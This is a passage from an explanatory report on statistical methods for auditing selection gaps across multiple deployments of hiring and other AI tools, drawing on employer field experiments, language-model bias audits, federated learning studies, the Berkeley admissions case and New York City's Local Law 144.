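shrunken gap = average gap + *w* × (observed gap − average gap), where *w* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²)

If the average gap is 5 points and a deployment with 200 people per group has an observed gap of 17, *w* is 12 / 36 and the shrunken gap is 5 + (17 − 5) / 3 = 9 points. With 2,000 people per group, *w* is 12 / 14.4 and the shrunken gap is 15 points. The same observed gap is much stronger evidence of a real difference when it comes from a large employer.

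Shrunken gaps predict the true gaps better than the observed gaps do, but they vary less than the true gaps. In the example with 200 people per group, the observed gaps have a standard deviation of 6 points, the true gaps 3.5 and the shrunken gaps only 2. An auditor who reported the spread of the shrunken gaps would understate how much the deployments differ.

When there are few deployments, *w* depends on a very uncertain estimate of τ². With five deployments, that estimate is zero or negative in 38% of audits even when the true standard deviation is 3.5 points. Every shrunken gap then equals the average, and an employer with a serious problem looks like all the others.

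### Gaps that change sign

Gaps of 2 and 12 points give the same Q as gaps of −5 and +5, although in the second case the tool favours a different group in each deployment. Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test for such reversals in 1985, to find out whether a medical treatment helps some patients and harms others. The analyst adds up *g*²/*s*² separately for the deployments with positive gaps and those with negative gaps, and takes the smaller sum. The result is significant at the 5% level if that sum exceeds 2.71 with two deployments, 6.50 with five or 10.99 with ten.

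The two employers in the earlier example have opposite 40-point gaps and 50 applicants per group, so the squared standard error of each gap is (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 50 = 0.008. Both sums are 0.4² / 0.008 = 20, far above 2.71.

Smaller reversals are hard to detect. With two deployments and standard errors of 4.9 points, one gap has to be above +8.1 points and the other below −8.1 (√2.71 × 4.9 = 8.1). If the true gaps are +8 and −8, that happens in only about a quarter of audits. Adding deployments does not help if only one of them is reversed, because the threshold rises. With ten deployments, a single reversed gap would have to exceed √10.99 × 4.9 = 16 points. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that the tool favours the same group everywhere.

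### An experiment on 108 large employers

The fullest attempt to measure how discrimination varies between organisations is an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent about 84,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. They planned to sample 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and to send every job four pairs of applications. In each pair, one application had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The outcome was whether the employer tried to contact the applicant within 30 days.

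Because the researchers assigned names at random, Black and white applicants were alike on average at every company, so a company's gap cannot come from who chose to apply there. In an audit of real applicants, correcting for noise would show how much the gaps vary, but part of that variation could still come from differences between the applicants.

Employers contacted 25.1% of the white applicants and 23.0% of the Black applicants. To find out how much the gap varied, Kline and colleagues estimated

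variance of true gaps = (107/108) × (variance of the 108 estimated gaps − average squared standard error)

The researchers calculated each company's standard error from the differences between its own jobs. They proved that using these standard errors to correct for sampling noise is equivalent to replacing each company's squared gap with the average product of the gaps at two different jobs in that company. Splitting the data into halves relies on the same idea.

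| | Race | Gender | Age over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square statistic for equal gaps (107 degrees of freedom) | 276.5 | 205.2 | 144.6 |
| Standard deviation of true gaps | 1.9 points | 2.7 points | 1.0 point |
| The same, from products of gaps in different waves | 1.7 points | 2.9 points | 0.4 points |

The companies differed on all three characteristics by more than chance would explain. Sampling took place in five waves, and noise in one wave is independent of noise in another, so the similar figures for race and gender in the last two rows indicate that the differences between companies lasted. The evidence for age is much weaker.

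Applying the formula for I² to the chi-square statistics gives about 61% for race and 48% for gender, even though the gender gaps vary more, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points against 1.9 for race. The experiment measured the gender gaps less precisely, partly because it did not balance the sexes within each job, and this lowers their I².

The gender result is also a real example of gaps that disappear when data are pooled. Across all the companies, men and women had almost exactly the same chance of a contact. But tests rejected the hypothesis that no company discriminated against men and, more narrowly (p = 0.05), the hypothesis that none discriminated against women. There was no evidence that any company favoured Black applicants. Instead of the Gail–Simon procedure, Kline and colleagues used a newer test that leaves out companies with gaps clearly in one direction, so that they do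 not raise the threshold for the rest.

#### How concentrated the discrimination was

Noise makes gaps look more concentrated in a few companies than they are, because the largest observed gaps are partly due to chance. The researchers therefore estimated the distribution of the true gaps before measuring concentration. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost, while the fifth with the smallest gaps accounted for less than 5%. For gender, counting gaps in either direction, the top fifth accounted for 56% of lost contacts.

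These figures describe company averages. The true racial gaps at individual jobs had a standard deviation of 7.3 points, so differences between companies make up only about (1.9 / 7.3)², or 7%, of the variation between jobs. A company's average can therefore be informative about the company as a whole but is a poor predictor of the gap at any particular job there.

Naming the companies that discriminate is harder than showing that some do. If none of the 108 did, about five would still have a p-value below 0.05, and in fact 31 did, in a test for discrimination against Black applicants. From the number of large p-values, Kline and colleagues estimated that at most 39% of companies had no such gap. They then looked for the longest list on which no more than 5% of the companies should be there by mistake. It contained 23 companies, and the last of them had a p-value of 0.0257, so the expected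 share of mistakes is

0.391 × 0.0257 × 108 / 23 = 0.047

or about one company. Together the 23 accounted for roughly 37% of lost contacts.

The main analysis listed 23 companies, but the number depends on the method. Other ways of computing p-values and estimating the share of companies without a gap gave between 20 and 35, and testing for a gap in either direction gave 8. For gender, the evidence that companies differed was overwhelming, but the method could identify only one company, an apparel retailer that favoured women. Many noisy estimates can establish that gaps vary without showing which ones are large.

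The choice of shrinkage method also matters most for the companies with the largest gaps. The largest estimated gap, at an auto dealer or service firm, was 9.5 points, with a standard error of 2.0. The formula above would shrink this to about 5.5 points. That formula is the best method if true gaps follow a bell curve, but the estimated distribution had a long tail of companies with large gaps. Allowing for that tail gave an estimate of 8.4 points.

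Hiring software seems to explain only a small part of the differences. Of the 108 companies, 83 used an outside provider's application system. The paper reports that these providers explain 0.1% of the variation in racial gaps, but its calculation has a misplaced decimal point. The standard deviations in its own tables give (0.59 / 1.85)², or about 10%. Industry explains 58%. The corrected figure still supports the conclusion that the platforms are not the main cause, but less strongly.

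#### Grades instead of ranks

A follow-up paper, *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024), named 97 of the companies and graded them. The grading gave a wrong ordering of two companies four times the weight of a right one, so it was worth separating a pair only with at least 80% confidence. For race, the data supported three grades, with only two companies in the worst grade and 3.9% of pairs expected to be in the wrong order. Adding information on industry raised the number of grades to four and put nine companies in the worst one, but it also raised the expected share of pairs in the wrong order to 5.6%. If about 1,000 applications per company support only three or four grades, an auditor should be wary of publishing a league table of deployments with a few hundred applicants each.

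Evidence on single jobs is weaker still. *Audits as Evidence* (2019), which develops methods for detecting individual discriminators, found strong evidence in several earlier experiments that discrimination varies between jobs. But Gu, Ignatiadis and Shaikh (2025), in *Reasonable uncertainty*, rechecked two published estimates from an experiment in Mexico City. The estimates were that an employer has at least a 74% chance of discriminating against men if it calls back one woman and no men, and at least a 97% chance if it calls back four women and no men. When they allowed for sampling error in the estimated distribution of callback rates, the first lower bound fell to 2%, while the second fell only to 88%. An auditor who uses data from other deployments to judge one deployment therefore has to account for the uncertainty in the estimates from those other deployments.

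### What a small deployment can reveal

Before testing a deployment, an auditor can calculate the smallest gap the test could detect for a group of a given size. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* calls this the minimal detectable disparity, and describes a "no-power zone" in which an auditor cannot reject fairness using the data. It proposes standard large-sample tests for large groups and Bayesian inference for small ones.

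A common convention is to ask for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level, which requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors. At selection rates near 40%, this gives

| People per group | Standard error | Smallest gap the test would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.9 points | 61 points |
| 200 | 4.9 points | 14 points |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 6 points |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 2 points |

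The first row is approximate because the formula assumes large samples. If an audit covers many deployments, publishing this number next to each result lets readers distinguish deployments with no large gap from those where the audit could not have detected one.

Small deployments can be informative together. If fifty deployments each had 200 people per group, and the observed gaps had a standard deviation of 6 points, the average gap would have a standard error of 6 / √50, or about 0.8 points, even though an audit of any one deployment could miss a gap of 10 points.

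### Testing against a tolerance

In very large deployments, even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 20,000 people per group, the standard error is 0.49 points, so a gap of one point is enough. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) therefore tests whether a disparity exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance, instead of whether it differs from zero. The method computes a lower confidence bound for the disparity and declares a violation only if that bound is above the tolerance.

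Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the observed gap is 12. With 200 people per group, the standard error is 4.9 points, so the one-sided 95% lower bound is 12 − 1.645 × 4.9 = 3.9 points. This is good evidence of a gap, but not of a gap larger than the tolerance. With 2,000 people per group, the lower bound is 9.5 points, which is above the tolerance, so the gap counts as a violation.

Failing to find a violation does not prove compliance. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, an earlier paper by Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), issues a "certificate of fairness" whenever the confidence interval for the disparity contains zero. Small samples make the certificate easier to get because they widen the interval. By the ordinary formula for the interval, a deployment with ten people per group would get the certificate with an observed gap of 40 points. To show that a gap is within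 5 points, an auditor should require the whole interval to lie within 5 points of zero. Even with an observed gap of exactly zero, that takes about 520 people per group if each side of the interval is a one-sided 95% bound.

When an auditor tests many deployments, some may fail by chance. If 100 deployments all had true gaps exactly at the tolerance, about five would fail. Tang and colleagues combine their test with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flags that are false. They prove that this limit holds in large samples when the groups tested do not overlap. Separate deployments meet this condition if nobody applies to more than one. The auditor must also choose the direction of the gap before testing, and run the test twice to check both directions.

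For early warnings, the same paper offers more sensitive tests that miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms near the tolerance. An auditor could screen every deployment with these tests, then apply the strict test to the ones that stand out. The strict test should use new data, because sampling noise will tend to have inflated the first-sample gaps of deployments selected for large observed gaps.

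### Searching for the places that differ

All of these tests require the auditor to choose which groups to compare. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) describes a method that searches for the groups. It sorts people by a characteristic such as age and keeps a running total of the differences between each person's prediction error and the average error. If the errors are unrelated to age, the total stays near zero. If the total moves too far from zero, the method splits the data where it is farthest away and repeats the search in each part. A second test, on the squared errors, finds groups whose predictions are erratic rather than consistently too high or too low.

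An auditor could include the deployment as a characteristic. Deployments have no natural order, so the method would sort them by average error in half the data and run the test on the other half. This could reveal clusters of employers where the tool goes wrong in the same way. But with a hundred small deployments, the order from the first half would be mostly noise, and the test would have little power.

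The search also requires data on how people turned out, which employers rarely have for those they rejected. A split between employers shows only that the tool's errors differ between them. To find a gap between demographic groups that exists at some employers but not others, the method would have to split the data by employer and then by group, leaving fewer people at each step.

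## What have audits of AI systems across several deployments found?

Different auditors can find very different gaps in the same unchanged model. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* simulated 20 auditors, who each compared how often one language model flagged online comments about two groups as toxic. When every auditor held a similar mix of comments, the middle 90% of their estimates spanned 0.14, or 14 percentage points. With the most uneven split, they spanned 1.81 out of a possible 2 (a gap must lie between −1 and 1), and many auditors found a gap in the opposite direction to the true one.

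If the gaps follow a normal distribution, a 14-point span means a standard deviation of about 4 points (0.14 / 3.29), which is roughly what sampling noise would produce with a few hundred comments per group. The rest of the spread came from how the comments were divided. Suppose a model flags all insulting comments and no others, regardless of group. One auditor has ten comments about each group, and nine of the comments about group 0 are insulting, compared with one of those about group 1. This auditor finds a gap of 80 points. A second auditor with the reverse mix finds a gap of −80 points, and the pooled gap is zero. Both auditors measured correctly, but the gaps they found come from their mix of comments, since the model applies the same rule to both groups.

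Gap heterogeneity is therefore not enough to show that a system behaves differently in different places. Kitagawa's method would count both 80-point gaps as within-deployment gaps because it does not account for what the comments say. An uneven split also leaves some auditors with only a few comments about one group, so their estimates can be extreme by chance. The spread alone does not show how much each cause contributes.

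Adding up the auditors' counts to get the pooled gap weights each auditor's flag rate for a group by that auditor's share of the group's comments. In one comparison, the model's flag rate was about 23 percentage points higher for comments about Muslims than for comments about Christians. This figure is correct for the dataset, but the gap could arise either because the model treated similar comments differently or because the comments about Muslims were more often abusive.

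### Identical applications under different names

An auditor can remove differences in content by sending the same text several times and changing only the name. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues varied people's demographic details in this way across 70 kinds of decision and found that a language model favoured women and racial minorities. Other researchers using similar designs found penalties against minority applicants.

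Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the way models are asked to judge applications explains this disagreement. They took 12 applications each for hiring, lending and emergency triage, paired every application with each of 40 names, and sent them to five current models. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them four at a time.

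The main analysis was a mixed-effects regression, which estimates the average effect of race as an ordinary regression does. It also treats the differences between applications and between names as random draws and estimates their variances. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring ratings, the difference between Black and white applicants varied across the five models by only about 0.02 standard deviations, but five models are too few to estimate that spread well.

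The published ratings also allow a test for gap heterogeneity between the three kinds of decision. A positive gap favours Black applicants.

| Decision | Gap in rating points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | +0.047 | 0.023 |
| Lending | +0.045 | 0.015 |
| Triage | +0.003 | 0.009 |

The weighted average gap is 0.017, and Cochran's Q is 1.7 + 3.4 + 2.6 = 7.7. This is above 5.99, the threshold for three gaps, so the gaps probably differ. The test is rough because the same models and names appear in all three rows, so the estimates are not fully independent. The gaps are also tiny, with the largest less than a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale.

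#### A composition effect inside an audit

A side test in the same study accidentally produced a composition effect. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the hiring instructions, and in one version applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower. But a flaw in the schedule that matched names to applications had put Black names on weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96 points, and the ones with white names averaged 3.39.

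When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect of the new wording on the gap was −0.01. They then reassigned the names so that every application had the same number from each group, and the gap was +0.01. Applications correspond to deployments here, since some score higher than others regardless of the name on them. The researchers could identify the cause because they controlled which names went on which applications and could repeat the test with the allocation corrected. An auditor of real applicants can compare groups within the same deployment but can't reassign applicants across deployments.

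#### Gaps that depend on the model or the job advertisement

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, sent 24,024 pairs of identical résumés, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, to each of 14 models. The pairs covered 6,006 real job postings from large US companies. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, so its gap was

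(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 points in favour of white applicants

Nine later models significantly favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points, and none significantly favoured white applicants. The gaps stated in the text for 12 models have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, far more than sampling noise would produce. Without GPT-3.5-turbo and one small Llama model, the standard deviation falls to under half a point.

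Selection cannot explain these differences, because every model evaluated the same applicants. An employer that switches models could therefore change the size or even the direction of its gap with the same applicants. But these gaps are averages over all the postings, so they do not show whether one model's gap varies from employer to employer.

Employers can also influence the gap through the wording of their job advertisements. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied this wording, for example between words about ambition and words about cooperation, and found that the wording itself triggered bias in the models' hiring decisions. Two employers with the same model and equally qualified applicants could therefore have different gaps, which an audit that uses one standard advertisement would miss.

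### How much variation comes from the prompt?

Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, used classical analysis of variance to measure how much a question's format affects fairness scores. They put questions from two fairness benchmarks to 13 models in 22 formats and ran each format five times. The formats differed only in how the answer choices were laid out and whether the model gave its answer before its reasons. For each model and question category, they calculated the share of the variance in the fairness score that the format explained. The median share was between 55% and 90%, depending on which fairness score was used.

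These shares need correcting for chance. With 22 formats and 110 scores, format would explain on average 21 / 109, or 19%, of the variance even if it made no difference. The standard correction is

1 − (1 − 0.55) × 109 / 88 = 0.44

so the lowest median falls from 55% to 44%, while the highest falls only from 90% to 88%. Format clearly matters, but the analysis compares it only with the noise between repeated runs of one model on one category. It does not show that format matters more than the choice of model.

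The paper also reports that a model's most biased score can be 57 times its least biased one, and that the direction of the bias sometimes reverses. In that example, the model's least biased score was −0.002 and its most biased was +0.122, on a scale from −1 to 1. Dividing by a number so close to zero exaggerates the difference. In each reversal listed for this model, one of the two scores is within 0.005 of zero.

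Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, separated the effect of a prompt's wording from the noise that appears when the same prompt is repeated. They tested eight models on 200 stereotype statements with 401 templates. Asking an equivalent question in three wordings produced unstable choices in 10.5% of cases, and repeating identical wording three times produced them in 6.3%, so more than half of the apparent effect of wording was noise. The largest interaction between two prompt features was between task and positive or negative sentiment, and it explained under 5% of the variance.

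In a comparison of audits that used the same number of queries, an audit with a single template missed the average over 18 conditions by 10.6 points, while one that drew templates at random missed it by 1.9 points. Balancing the templates across conditions reduced the error only slightly further, to 1.75 points. These results give an auditor of many deployments good reason to sample prompts that the deployments use rather than perfect one test prompt.

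A model can also be noisier in some settings than in others, which a summary of its reliability may hide. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, submitted résumés for three jobs to eight AI platforms, three times each. The slower version of Gemini had an intraclass correlation of at least 0.90, which counts as excellent, but its repeated scores for the weakest résumé varied by 29.5% of their average. The intraclass correlation is a share of variance, so large differences between strong and weak résumés make the noise look small by comparison. When an auditor compares two names on one résumé, those differences are absent and all of the noise remains.

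### Averages that hide losses

Averaging over contexts can conceal harm even when the mix of contexts stays the same. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three language models to avoid gender bias and then tested them for other biases with BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. Half the questions are ambiguous, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The other half contain enough information to identify the right person. The table shows the share of correct answers to questions about physical appearance, before and after training.

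| Model | All questions | Ambiguous | Unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68.7% → 75.1% | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 65.7% | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.5% → 80.7% | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% |

All three models improved overall but got worse on the ambiguous questions. Paraschou and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox, though it fits only the broad description of the paradox. Ambiguous questions make up half of the total both before and after, so there is no composition effect, and the overall change is close to the average of the changes in the two halves. For Llama, that average is (20.3 − 14.3) / 2 = 3 points.

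The results also measure accuracy rather than a gap between groups. A wrong answer to an ambiguous question lowers the score whether it follows the stereotype or contradicts it. If the training only made the models more likely to name a person, accuracy would rise on questions that identify someone and fall on ambiguous ones. To distinguish this from an increase in bias, an auditor would have to count how often the wrong answers followed the stereotype.

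### When the division into silos changes the model

In all these audits, the model was finished before anyone divided up the data. In federated learning, the model is also trained on data from the silos, so selection into silos can change the model itself. Zanella, Delgado de Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction*, studied this with data from more than 50,000 phones in a European capital. They trained models to predict where each phone would go next, and compared the errors for high-, middle- and low-tier phones, classified by age, price and computing power.

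The researchers first considered analysis of variance. Levene's test showed unequal variances, which would have been a reason to use Welch's version, but the errors were also strongly skewed, with a mean of 737 metres and a median of 308. They therefore used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the errors from smallest to largest and compares the ranks between tiers.

The analysis still uses the classical sum-of-squares identity, but with ranks in place of metres. The reported effect size is the between-tier sum of squares of the ranks divided by their total sum of squares. With so many observations, Welch's test would probably have given reliable p-values too. The better reason to use ranks is that a few very bad predictions can dominate an average. But a share of the variance in ranks does not measure how many metres worse the predictions are for people with cheaper phones.

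The team then divided the phones among three silos in different ways and trained a new model each time. The table shows how the effect size for phone tier changed. The first column of results is for ordinary averaging of the silos' models, and the second is for FedProx, which penalizes differences between each silo's model and the shared model.

| Phones in each silo | Ordinary averaging | FedProx |
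|---|---|---|
| The natural mix, with 49% high-tier | Baseline | −21% |
| Equal numbers from each tier | −34% | −20% |
| Mostly one tier | +48% | +21% |
| Only one tier | +37% | +1% |

If the silos are equally large, the second and last rows have the same overall mix of phones and differ only in how the phones are allocated across silos. With ordinary averaging, the effect size is about twice as large when each silo has a single tier (1.37 / 0.66 = 2.1). With FedProx, it is only about 1.3 times as large. Average accuracy hardly changed in any of these cases.

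Kitagawa's method could not detect this effect of selection, because it takes the finished model's outputs as given. Zanella and colleagues detected it by reassigning the phones and retraining the model. Their evidence comes from one city, two weeks and three constructed silos, and phone tier is only weakly related to how deprived a person's neighbourhood is.

Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues (2025), in *FeDa4Fair*, found a related problem with US census data, using the 50 states and Puerto Rico as silos. For most states, a jointly trained model had larger gaps by sex and by race than the state's own model. When they added a method to reduce the gap by sex, that gap shrank in every state, but gaps by race were larger than in the states' own models. The researchers had removed some records to strengthen the original gaps, so the experiment, like the artificial COMPAS silos, shows what an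 allocation can do to local gaps but not how often real institutions produce such an allocation.

### Evidence from real employers and hospitals

Real deployments provide less detail. Webster describes a study by Kassir and colleagues, who are affiliated with a commercial hiring platform. The platform assessed about 400,000 candidates with 60 models built for 26 employers. The impact ratios, in which one group's selection rate is divided by another's, were 0.93 for Black compared with white candidates, 0.97 for Hispanic compared with white candidates, and 0.98 for women compared with men.

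These ratios are close to 1, but they combine all 60 models. An overall ratio of 0.93 could mean that every model had a ratio near 0.93, or that some had ratios of 0.75 and others favoured Black candidates. Even a list of 26 separate ratios would not show whether the models or the applicants caused the differences, because both differ. To find out, an auditor could send the same test applications to all 60 models.

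In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 24 configurations of 17 language models the same descriptions of patients in pain, varying only the patient's race and sex. Differences in the pain ratings were all within one point on a ten-point scale, and none of 1,386 comparisons between groups was significant after correction. But the share of responses that gave the same white male patient the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations.

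This is level heterogeneity on a very large scale, with no detected gap heterogeneity. For opioids the second finding is weak, since the first of the paper's two studies could not rule out gaps of about 20 points. The differences in level would also matter to an auditor who pooled hospitals. Suppose one hospital used the 93% configuration and another the 6% one, and that 60% of group 0's patients and 40% of group 1's went to the first. The composition formula gives

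(0.6 − 0.4) × (0.93 − 0.06) = 0.17

or a pooled gap of 17 points, with equal treatment inside both hospitals.

Evaluations with real patients also show differences between sites. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) compared a model's performance at two sites in a screening dataset. Its sensitivity, the share of cancers it detected, was 14 points higher at the second site, even though the first had supplied more of the training data. Differences in scanners, patients or how each site recorded diagnoses could explain this. The difference in overall sensitivity doesn't show whether the gap between, say, younger and older women was the same at both sites.

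Despite its title, *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) covers a single large academic centre. The software, which looks for blood clots in the lungs, performed about equally well across age and sex, but the study had too few patients from racial and ethnic minorities for a firm conclusion about those groups. The study treated the diagnoses in radiologists' reports as correct, but the radiologists wrote those reports while the hospital was already using the software. If they tended to follow it, they would have repeated some of its mistakes, and any difference between groups in those mistakes would be harder to detect.

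To tell whether a gap between groups varies from hospital to hospital, a study needs results by group at more than one hospital. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies in one narrow field. Only 27 tested a model at a hospital that had not supplied training data, and accuracy there was typically about 6 points lower. Only 11 reported results by characteristics of the mothers, so at most 11 could have checked whether such gaps varied between hospitals. Five of those 11 found significant accuracy gaps of more than 5 points between groups of mothers.

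## Is a gap caused by selection unfair, and how do rules and courts treat pooled data?

A decomposition can show that a pooled gap comes from where people applied, but not whether the gap is unfair. Fairness depends on why the groups applied to different places and why some places accept more people than others. In the classic example, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of women than of men to graduate study in 1973, mainly because women applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

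### Berkeley's graduate admissions

Berkeley's graduate school admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants, according to DePaul University's teaching page *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. But departments chose their own students, so Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell examined each department separately in a 1975 paper in *Science*. Of the 85 departments they could test, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected and six admitted significantly fewer men. After adjusting for how hard each department was to get into, they found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women.

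*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications.

| Department | Men who applied | Women who applied | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
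| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

More than half of the men applied to A or B, the two departments that admitted most of their applicants, compared with 7% of the women. To remove the effect of this difference, Freedman and colleagues weighted each department's admission rates by its total number of applicants, men and women combined, which gave overall rates of 39% for men and 43% for women.

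Kitagawa's method shows how much that result depends on the weights. Positive numbers favour men.

| Shares used for the within part | Within departments | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Men's | −7.0 points | +21.2 points |
| All applicants' | −4.1 points | +18.3 points |
| Women's | 0.0 points | +14.2 points |

Composition explains the whole pooled gap of 14.2 points under any of these weights. The apparent preference for women depends more on the choice of weights. It comes mostly from department A, which favoured women by 20 points but received only 6% of their applications. If each department is weighted by its share of women's applications, women's advantage at A, B, D and F almost exactly balances their disadvantage at C and E.

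Bickel and his co-authors assumed that men and women applying to the same department were equally well qualified, which they could not check from the admission figures. They thought the admissions committees seemed fair on the whole, and traced the injustice to earlier schooling and socialization, which had steered women towards fields that were more crowded, had less funding and often led to worse jobs.

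Later writers have questioned whether the university was blameless. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan point out in their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* that the data do not show why women avoided some departments. Those departments' advertising may have discouraged women, or they may have had a reputation for treating women badly. UC Berkeley's *Report of the Subcommittee on the Status of Academic Women* (1970) had concluded that the university was discriminating against women, "consciously or not", because so few of them held academic posts. A low total is also pooled evidence and does not show who was responsible, but the shortage of women on the staff could well have put some applicants off.

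The university also had some control over the other part of the composition effect, the difference in admission rates between departments. Moving places and funding from A and B to the other four departments would have narrowed the gap, even if everyone had applied to the same departments.

### Judging each deployment or the whole system

The main argument for judging each deployment separately is that an employer controls how it treats its own applicants but has little control over who applies elsewhere. In the running example, employer B selects 20% of both groups, and the pooled gap is 24 points. To close that gap alone, B would have to select 24 more people from group 1, raising its total from 16 to 40 of its 80 group 1 applicants. Selecting 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 would be unfair to its applicants from group 0. Since 1991, US federal law has also barred employers from using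 different cut-off scores on employment tests by race or sex.

This argument is stronger when gaps in opposite directions cancel in the pooled data. A woman who misses out on a job because one employer favours men does not benefit from another employer's preference for women unless she also applies there.

But if auditors judge only individual deployments, nobody is accountable for a gap caused by how applicants are distributed among them. A recruiter could steer one group towards employers with few vacancies, and every employer would still pass its own audit. The scoring tool's supplier may do the steering itself. Workday, whose hiring software many large companies use, offers a feature called Fetch that suggests past applicants to recruiters. If such a feature mostly suggested one group for jobs with few vacancies, the pooled selection rates would differ even if each job selected the groups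 at equal rates.

Unequal outcomes also matter to the people affected, whoever caused them, and even a pooled gap can understate the inequality because it usually counts applications, not people. Suppose 100 people from each group apply to the same two employers, and both employers select half of each group. If the employers' decisions about group 0 are independent, about 25 people in group 0 get no offer. If the employers' tools agree on everyone in group 1, 50 people in group 1 get no offer. The selection rate is 50% for both groups at both employers, so the pooled and local gaps are all zero despite this difference.

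Who can act depends on the cause of the gap, and a decomposition narrows down the cause only partly.

| Cause | Who could change it |
|---|---|
| One employer treats comparable applicants differently | That employer |
| The tool scores comparable applicants differently wherever it is used | The vendor, or employers that stop using the tool |
| A recruiter or job-matching service steers the groups to different employers | The recruiter or the service |
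| The groups live in different areas or have trained for different work | Mostly schools, transport planners and governments |
| Some deployments have fewer places | Whoever sets their budgets, and sometimes nobody |

The first two causes produce gaps within deployments, the next two affect how the groups are distributed across deployments, and the last affects the levels. A pooled gap alone is therefore a reason to investigate, but a weak basis for penalizing any particular employer. Institutions have still had to choose which figures to require or accept.

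### New York City's shared audits

Local Law 144 requires an annual independent bias audit of automated hiring tools used in New York City. The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Auditors must calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city department that enforces the law, allows employers that use the same tool to rely on one audit if they give the auditor any historical data they have.

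When an auditor adds up the employers' figures, the impact ratio measures the pooled gap. In the running example, both employers treat the groups alike, so each would have a ratio of 1.00 if audited alone, but the ratio in their shared audit would be 28 / 52 = 0.54. Pooling can also hide a gap within each employer, which may be worse for applicants. If half of each group applies to each employer, and the employers have opposite 40-point gaps, the pooled ratio is 40 / 40 = 1.00. Employer A could rely on that audit even though A selects 60% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, a ratio of 0.33.

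Pooling can distort the results even more for tools that score applicants, where the rule compares the shares of each group that score above the sample median. Suppose everyone who applies to A scores higher than everyone who applies to B, and the groups have identical scores within each employer. If applicants are allocated as in the running example, 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 are above the pooled median, so the ratio is 0.25. Using each employer's own median would give a ratio of 1.00.

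An employer without enough historical data can use an audit based on test data. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the published summary must then explain why the auditor did not use historical data and how the test data were produced. Sending identical applications under different names would remove composition effects, but a test sample that differs between groups could create new ones.

The law does not set a minimum ratio for tools, so it works mainly through public disclosure. That makes it more important for a shared audit to list each employer's selection rates as well as the total.

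City officials have enforced the law since July 2023. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of published audits. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but it would not show whether a ratio of 0.54 came from selection or from unequal treatment.

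### Medicare's two hospital measures

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs US public health insurance for older people, developed two measures for hospitals instead of relying on one pooled number. The measures concern "dual-eligible" patients, who have both Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. CMS began sending hospitals confidential results in 2018, starting with readmissions after pneumonia.

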